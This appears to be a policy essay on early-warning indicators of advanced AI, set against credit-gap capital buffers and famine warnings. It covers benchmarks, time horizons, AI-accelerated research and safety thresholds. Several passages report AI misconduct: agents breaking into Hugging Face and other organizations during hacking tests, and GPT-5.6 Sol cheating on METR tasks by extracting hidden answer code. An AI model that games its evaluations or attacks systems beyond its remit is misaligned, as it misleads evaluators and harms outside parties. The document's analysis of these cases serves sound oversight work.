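If firms stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, AI's effect on employment may appear first among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. This could be an early sign of wider job losses, or it could stay confined to young people. A general slump in hiring would also hurt beginners.

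Incidents are the AI equivalent of near misses and should come before more serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Also in July, Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

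These cases are serious, but they don't form a time series, because there is no standard definition of an incident and the number made public depends on what companies detect and disclose. As with pilots' reports of their mistakes, better monitoring could raise the count even if AI were becoming safer. Calculating a rate from Chan and colleagues' metric for subversion incidents would require an agreed definition and a record of how much AI work the company monitored.

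### RAND's signals and indicators

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about when advanced AI might arrive. One kind is scaling laws, the regular improvements in models that come with more compute and data.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can invest too much or too little |
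| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the people who give forecasts are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | The pattern may break with new designs or training methods |
| Forecasts of a specific date | Low | They have no track record and are very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

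According to a note to the table, a "high" rating means that a signal is consistent and independent, not that it accurately predicts particular dates. The distinction matters for compute, which is a reliable signal but not a very diagnostic one, in Heuer and Pherson's terms, because it would probably be growing fast in 2026 whether advanced AI were four years away or 25.

The third signal is also less uniform than its rating suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 some prominent forecasters moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who went from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider this minor compared with the longer shift since five years earlier, when typical forecasts were 2050 or later. That is a fair description of opinion, but survey respondents, forecasters and modellers all follow the same news about AI, so their forecasts are not independent.

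A second RAND table lists five areas to monitor and links each to a question experts disagree on. Sarma and colleagues intend the table for regular assessment, not as a set of automatic triggers.

| Area | Status in early 2026 | Question that progress would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Matches experts on some tests, but far below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Are current methods enough for general reasoning? |
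| Automation of AI research | Large reported gains in productivity; people still direct the research | Could AI greatly speed up its own development? |
| Economic value | Some workers are more productive; no visible effect in national statistics | How far does economic change lag behind capability? |
| Compute investment | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Does more compute keep bringing better models? |
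| Security-sensitive abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Is knowledge turning into practical ability? |

Parts of the status column went out of date within months. Astra's FrontierMath score exceeded the reading in the first row, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security under its own safety rules. Anyone using the table needs to check the readings each time.

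The questions in the last column are likely to stay useful for longer, and they make mixed evidence easier to interpret. In McKinsey's figures, for example, firms' use of AI has widened, but the share reporting an effect on earnings has not grown. This supports the view that economic change will come well after advances in capability, but earnings could look much the same in the early months of a rapid change.

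## What tests of the AI indicators have shown

Nobody can calculate a hit rate for indicators of advanced AI, because advanced AI has not arrived. False alarms are just as hard to count, because an alarm can be called false only after its warning window has closed without the event, and most forecasts of advanced AI still have years to run. As a result, nobody can say whether METR's time horizon gives better or worse warning than the credit gap.

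Researchers can still check how much a score changes when someone runs or marks the test differently, whether the trend in past scores predicts later ones, and whether models with higher scores get more done outside the test. An indicator that passed these checks might still not give warning of advanced AI, but failing them would be a good reason to ignore it.

### One model, several scores

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug or breaking a task's rules. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating attempts.

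| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The first rule assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, and the last assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out also affects the estimate, because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

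The measurement was already imprecise before cheating became a problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has few tasks that take people days, so a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate substantially.

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores from the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. One harness used OpenAI features that keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these features, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, raising the effort from "none" to "low" cut the score from 35.2 to 17.5 per cent, an odd result for a measure of reasoning.

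OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports still compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. This comparison makes Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, but it was eight times as high when both models used the standard harness.

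Both of Astra's scores are useful. An analyst tracking progress over time needs the same harness throughout. A government that wants to know what people could do with Astra should pay more attention to the higher score, because customers can use the better software too.

### Saturation, contamination and Goodhart's law

The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, saturating the tier. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

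Benchmarks can also make steady progress look sudden. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain in ability would raise a score of 50 per cent to 73, but a score of 2 per cent only to 5 and a score of 95 per cent only to 98. If a model improves at a constant rate, its score on a benchmark will therefore rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who watched only FrontierMath in mid-2025 would have seen scores change little just before most of their rise.

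The first and last scores in that rise also come from different problem sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The correction can explain only a little of the increase. If 42 per cent of the original tier had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would have equalled about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

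Errors in a benchmark matter more when scores are near the maximum, as OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench show. In this benchmark, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check their fixes. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how software developers checked 1,699 of the problems. OpenAI discarded 68 per cent of these and helped to select 500 sound ones for a new version.

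In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84 per cent. A model near that level may gain a few more points by guessing what the faulty tests check for.

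The second audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This contamination inflates scores. A model that can solve 60 per cent of new problems but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 would score 68 per cent. Contamination can also distort the trend in scores, because a benchmark's problems and answers spread across the internet after its release, and later models train on more of them.

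Developers also have reasons to target a well-known benchmark. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A company can train its models on tasks that resemble the benchmark, or publish the results from whichever harness works best. Neither is dishonest, but both make scores rise faster than general ability. Sol's cheating is a more direct example, because the model raised its score without doing the task.

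It is hard to find a measure that avoids this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing companies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. If governments limited perplexity, companies could put more effort into those later stages, and the measure would miss the resulting progress.

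### How far a trend carries

Forecasters often extend the trend in the time horizon to predict when AI will complete much longer projects. METR's January 2026 table gives different doubling times depending on where the trend starts. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly, as the table below shows for the strictest of Sol's three horizons. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work.

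| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | Time to go from 11.3 to 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to the seven-month trend since 2019 | 12 times | 19 months |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023 | 48 times | 12 months |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024 | about 300 times | 8 months |

Forecasters have reasons to use either the recent trend or the longer one in the table. The recent trend is more relevant if companies have found a faster way to improve their models. The longer trend is less likely to reflect a temporary burst of progress, and Farmer and Lafond's formula for trend errors implies that long forecasts are especially unreliable when they are based on short records.

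The starting point matters at least as much as the doubling time. With a horizon of 71 hours, Sol would have been about five weeks from the 80-hour mark even on the slowest trend. If cheating counts as success, it had already passed the mark when METR tested it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider forecasts that put advanced AI far off if AI completes multiweek software projects unaided. Whether the time-horizon data already show this depends on whether cheating counts as success.

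### Forecasts that have come due

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) backtested forecasts of benchmark scores for models trained with ten times as much computing power as those used to fit the trend. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large group of tasks and 18 points for single tasks. Forecasts of general progress are therefore more dependable than forecasts of a particular ability, but governments often want warning of a particular ability, such as hacking.

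*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods on 38 models, then forecast that the best AI agents would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score that companies had reported by then was about 81 per cent. An error of about six points in a year is good, although scores were already close to the benchmark's maximum and could not have risen much further.

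People who forecast by judgement have erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how AI would perform by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the results. On three benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 7 to 20 per cent to the scores AI reached, and AI experts 21 to 44 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

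Both groups were too cautious on all four questions. This is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than four independent errors would be, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve between 2022 and 2025, and anyone who misjudged that pace would have been wrong on all of them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions of very fast progress. Readers soon began to check them. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, which had an 80 per cent time horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader pointed out that the fastest curve associated with *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. A third noted that the scenario had expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench by the end of the summer, when the best score was about 75 per cent. Given the later audit,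 85 per cent was probably close to the most that a model could legitimately score.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing the grade, but they also chose which predictions to count and how to combine them.

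Commentators looking at later data disagree about whether the scenario was too fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI's contribution to AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI's performance on real work at OpenAI is far behind it and falling further back. They could both be correct, because they rely mainly on different measures. Zvi uses how quickly one company's benchmark scores are rising, and Naam uses how long a task OpenAI's staff can hand to an AI agent.

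### From scores to finished work

The best early evidence on real work came from a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR. They recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved 20 per cent.

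The trial is small, and an AI's mistakes could set its subjects back more than they would someone new to a project. It also tested tools from early 2025, so METR repeated it with later ones and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The estimated saving for 47 new recruits was 4 per cent, and that interval also included zero. The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

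The change from a loss to a probable saving fits the rise in benchmark scores, but the saving is much smaller than most people would expect from those scores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap on a larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Downloads are a crude measure of value, since many new programs may compete for the same users, but counting lines of code would have greatly exaggerated what users gained.

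OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on real research. The November 2026 update to its *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete tasks by themselves, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but the agents still fail on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while leading models have a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. Fitting a METR-style curve to the four figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, between the long-run trend and the recent one. On the same curve, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.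 These estimates are rough, particularly for tasks shorter than those OpenAI reported, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data predicted.

OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success also varies with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, and a single horizon averages over these differences.

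The gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's is not surprising. METR's account of its method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, listed ways in which its tasks were easier than real ones, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. Software can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He is right that a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an employer can hand over two days of ordinary work. But he goes too far in concluding that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, since OpenAI's figures for real tasks have risen as well.

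Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since revised METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so progress on these may be a poor guide to progress on work that needs judgement.

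METR's "expenditure horizon" compares AI with people by cost. It is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, and below it the AI is the better buy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the models started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so easy gains were scarce.

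People who expect AI to have large effects can reply that benchmarks measure ability and that results take time to follow. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Bottlenecks can also hide a real improvement. In an example from a comment on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, coding takes half of a team's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, so even instant coding could at most double the team's output. A much larger rise in code, like the one Demirer and colleagues found, may then be mostly code that nobody finishes or uses.

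This reply is reasonable, but its supporters could use it to excuse any disappointing result unless they say what they expect to see. If the cause is a lag, firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar firms after a few years. If it is a bottleneck, the remaining human steps, such as reviewing code, should take up a growing share of people's time. Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' time because they doubt that benchmark results translate directly into productivity.

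### Has AI sped up AI research?

The automation of AI research is the only case where a company has set a numerical warning threshold and outsiders have checked it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. For the threshold to be met, overall AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to extra computing power or other inputs.

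In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, even though Claude's share of the company's research was rising fast. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

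METR reached that view after its staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the same investigation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the acceleration is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An alarm set at 2 falls within that interval, so the index alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

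The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. OpenAI's progress shows less sign of a jump. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 for the trend since late 2024.

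METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing the details would help others to go faster.

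Staff estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial supports that view, since developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Even an accurate self-rating would describe one person's work rather than the pace of the whole company.

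Anyone relying on public information would have received a later and weaker warning. Zvi notes that the released models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The estimates have risen as new models were added, from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.7 in a later document and 1.9 in November. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

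Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The first conclusion is plausible. The extrapolation relies on about a year of mostly redacted data from one company, and assumes that faster progress on checkable tasks will speed up the research decisions that people still make. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

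### Direction, pace and distance

The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is strong, because the gains appear even when measured in the least favourable way. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months without OpenAI's own harness. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled, even though most of that work has no public answer key to memorise.

The pace of progress is much less certain. A benchmark can rank two models correctly without showing how much better one is, since five points near the top of a scale may represent more progress than 20 in the middle. The Epoch index and the time horizon are meant to solve this with a common scale, but they depend on the same kinds of checkable task. The data support the claim that progress has been fast since 2024, but don't yet show whether it has accelerated across the industry, or by how much on work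 that requires judgement.

None of these tests shows how far away advanced AI is, because nobody knows which score would correspond to it. For example, before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize foundation expected that AI would still need more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, and that this would continue to distinguish the two. Six months later Astra, using OpenAI's features, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence. It is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation, which its puzzles did not measure because their rules and goals were fixed.

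## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and the people who would have to act often have reasons to wait. A central bank that raises capital requirements in a boom annoys banks and borrowers, and a government that sends aid before a famine may have to defend the expense if the famine never comes. Organisations can reduce the temptation to wait by choosing a response before the alarm, though they differ in how firmly they commit to it.

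| Design | What happens after an alarm | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | The response follows without a further decision | Drought insurance that pays out when a rainfall index falls below a set level | Nobody can correct a mistaken trigger in time |
| Guide | Officials start from a recommended response but may depart from it | The international guide for banks' capital buffers | Officials can explain the alarm away |
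| Prompt for review | Experts reconsider the evidence and decide what to do | A rule to revisit forecasts of advanced AI after a particular advance | The review may lead to nothing, or finish too late |

### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, created the countercyclical capital buffer, a capital requirement that authorities can raise in a credit boom and lower in a downturn. It is meant to let banks absorb losses without cutting their lending. Authorities set the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

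The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) links the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 2.5 per cent at a gap of 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 gives 1.25 per cent, so a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £2.5 billion of capital. Because the guide rises gradually with the gap, the exact reading matters less. A rise in the gap from 8.9 to 9.1 would switch on the alarm that Aldasoro and colleagues use, but would add only 0.06 percentage points to the guide.

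Authorities must calculate the guide and publish it regularly, but they can set the buffer above or below it if they explain why. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), describes the gap as a useful starting point that need not dominate the decision. For example, authorities might reasonably ignore a wide gap that appeared only because GDP had fallen. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reject a mechanical rule because every indicator is sometimes wrong, and a measure that works for most countries may fail in a particular one. They acknowledge that such a rule would help officials resist political pressure.

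Judgement matters most once a crisis begins, because the gap falls slowly and an automatic rule would keep the requirement high just when banks needed to use the capital. The Basel Committee therefore recommends that authorities release the buffer promptly, using evidence such as banks' losses or signs of stress in financial markets. A reduction, unlike an increase, takes effect immediately.

A correct alarm can also trigger too small a response. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes Bank of England analysis suggesting that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Authorities may set the buffer above 2.5 per cent, but following the guide would not have led them to do so.

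### Buffers that do not wait for an alarm

The guide is now zero in most large economies. *Cuando el crédito se adelanta a las crisis* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, gives the BIS figures for the last quarter of 2025. The last two columns of the table apply the Basel formula to them.

| Economy | Credit gap | Guide | Further rise needed before the guide leaves zero |
|---|---|---|---|
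| Spain | −26.8 | 0% | 28.8 points |
| Euro area | −18.4 | 0% | 20.4 points |
| United Kingdom | −17.8 | 0% | 19.8 points |
| United States | −11.5 | 0% | 13.5 points |
| China | −7.7 | 0% | 9.7 points |
| Brazil | 1.8 | 0% | 0.2 points |
| Japan | 6.8 | 1.5% | – |

Many of the negative gaps are partly due to the boom before 2008, which pulled the trend up. The trend adjusts so slowly that it stayed high while households and firms reduced their debts. Zero may still be right today, since lower debts probably make a crisis less likely. But if a new boom made the euro area's credit ratio rise five points a year faster than its trend, the guide would stay at zero for about four years.

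The Bank of Spain doubts that the standard gap is adequate by itself for Spain, partly because the long reduction in debt distorts it. The bank's own indicator stands at −2.4. Funcas cautions that the two figures come from different methods and are not directly comparable. Both put the guide at zero, but the Bank of Spain's indicator would need to rise only 4.4 points to raise the guide above zero, compared with 28.8 points for the standard gap.

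The gap also gives no warning of shocks that have nothing to do with credit. At the end of 2019, the buffer averaged only 0.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets in the EU, according to the ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025). When the pandemic struck, authorities freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, but only €12 billion came from this buffer because they had required banks to build up so little of it.

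Many authorities now require a positive buffer in normal times for this reason. The Basel Committee counted at least 17 that had adopted such a policy or were about to, with target rates from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The Bank of England is at the top of that range. It kept its buffer at 2 per cent in November 2026, as Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports, despite the wide negative gap. It had released earlier buffers after the EU referendum and at the start of the pandemic.

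The permanent cost of a standing buffer appears modest. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. But standing buffers are still far from universal. Central Banking's *Neutral counter-cyclical capital buffer averages less than 1%* reports a median of 0.3 per cent among 22 central banks in 2025. Some countries prefer other tools, and EU law still gives the credit gap a prominent role, although most authorities in the ECB/ESRB survey would like to reduce that role.

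### The Somalia famine of 2011

In 2010 and 2011 forecasters gave clear warnings of famine in Somalia, but most of the aid arrived too late. From August 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a UN food-security unit for Somalia warned of a coming drought. The rains failed at the end of that year, and in March 2011 FEWS NET warned that famine was possible in the south if the next rains failed too. They did, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in two regions, eleven months after the first warnings.

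Donors increased their funding sharply only after the declaration. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among Populations of Southern and Central Somalia Affected by Severe Food Insecurity and Famine during 2010–2012*, estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, roughly half of them children under five.

The famine declaration was a poor trigger because it was partly a lagging indicator. Among other conditions, it requires at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, or 200 a day in a region of a million.

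Hillbruner and Moloney (2012), in *When early warning is not enough*, argued that the warnings had been timely and accurate. They worked for the two organisations that issued the warnings, but the dates support their view. Rob Bailey, in the Chatham House report *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), put much of the blame on political incentives. A donor government that acts early risks criticism for wasting money or letting aid fall into the wrong hands, and it rarely faces consequences for waiting.

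Those incentives were especially strong in Somalia. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had barred several aid agencies. Agencies also feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if their supplies reached the group. Earlier funding would probably have saved many lives, but it would not have removed these obstacles.

### Money released by pre-agreed triggers

Some agencies now agree before a disaster on the trigger, the money and how to spend it. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered a payment from a UN emergency fund, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did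 not get the money. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had done less costly borrowing.

The result is encouraging, but the agency did not choose the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash, so it is weaker evidence that paying early is better than paying the same amount a few weeks later.

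Floods suit this method because forecasters can see high water moving downriver, and cash is quick to send. The method is harder to use for drought. Malawi bought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The insurer's model estimated that drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payout, while the government counted more than six million in need. A review found that the model had assumed the wrong type of maize. African Risk Capacity then agreed to pay about $8 million, but only in November 2016, months after the failed harvest.

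The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a similar problem with Ebola. Its insurance would pay only after at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them in that country, so the insurance paid nothing. The facility's cash fund, which had more flexible rules, did pay. Designers of automatic triggers therefore need to test them on many possible disasters, including terrible ones that would not meet the conditions.

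### Alert thresholds for AI

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they would use if a model had them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the thresholds for these capabilities "critical capability levels". One concerns how much a model could help someone plan a serious cyberattack.

DeepMind acts before a model reaches the critical level. Its "early warning evaluations" use a lower "alert threshold", which is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

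The distance between the two thresholds has to cover the time between tests and the time needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose a capability doubles every D months, the company tests every T months and safeguards take R months to prepare. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert threshold at one test, so nobody notices the danger until the next. The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than

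critical level × 2^(−(T + R)/D)

Suppose, for illustration, that the critical level were a time horizon of 40 hours, and that T and R were both three months. The alert threshold should be about 14 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or 10 hours if it doubles every three. A company that assumed a doubling time of four months when it was actually three could have its safeguards ready a month and a half late.

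This calculation leaves out measurement error, which can be larger than the margin itself. For example, METR's strictest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 14 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 40 hours. A cautious company would act on the upper end, which would cause more false alarms. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new model may improve suddenly.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins for this reason. It also recommends that each framework pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. When the danger passes a threshold, the protection must meet a stated standard, and if it can't, the company should pause. The paper scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with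 a median of 18.

Those scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, and the scoring involved judgement. The frameworks' wording is a more serious problem. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and often leave it unclear who would make the final decision. An outsider therefore can't predict what a company will do after an alarm, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

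### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI's framework has two main alarm levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber security as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, so the High alarm preceded the Critical one by about seven months.

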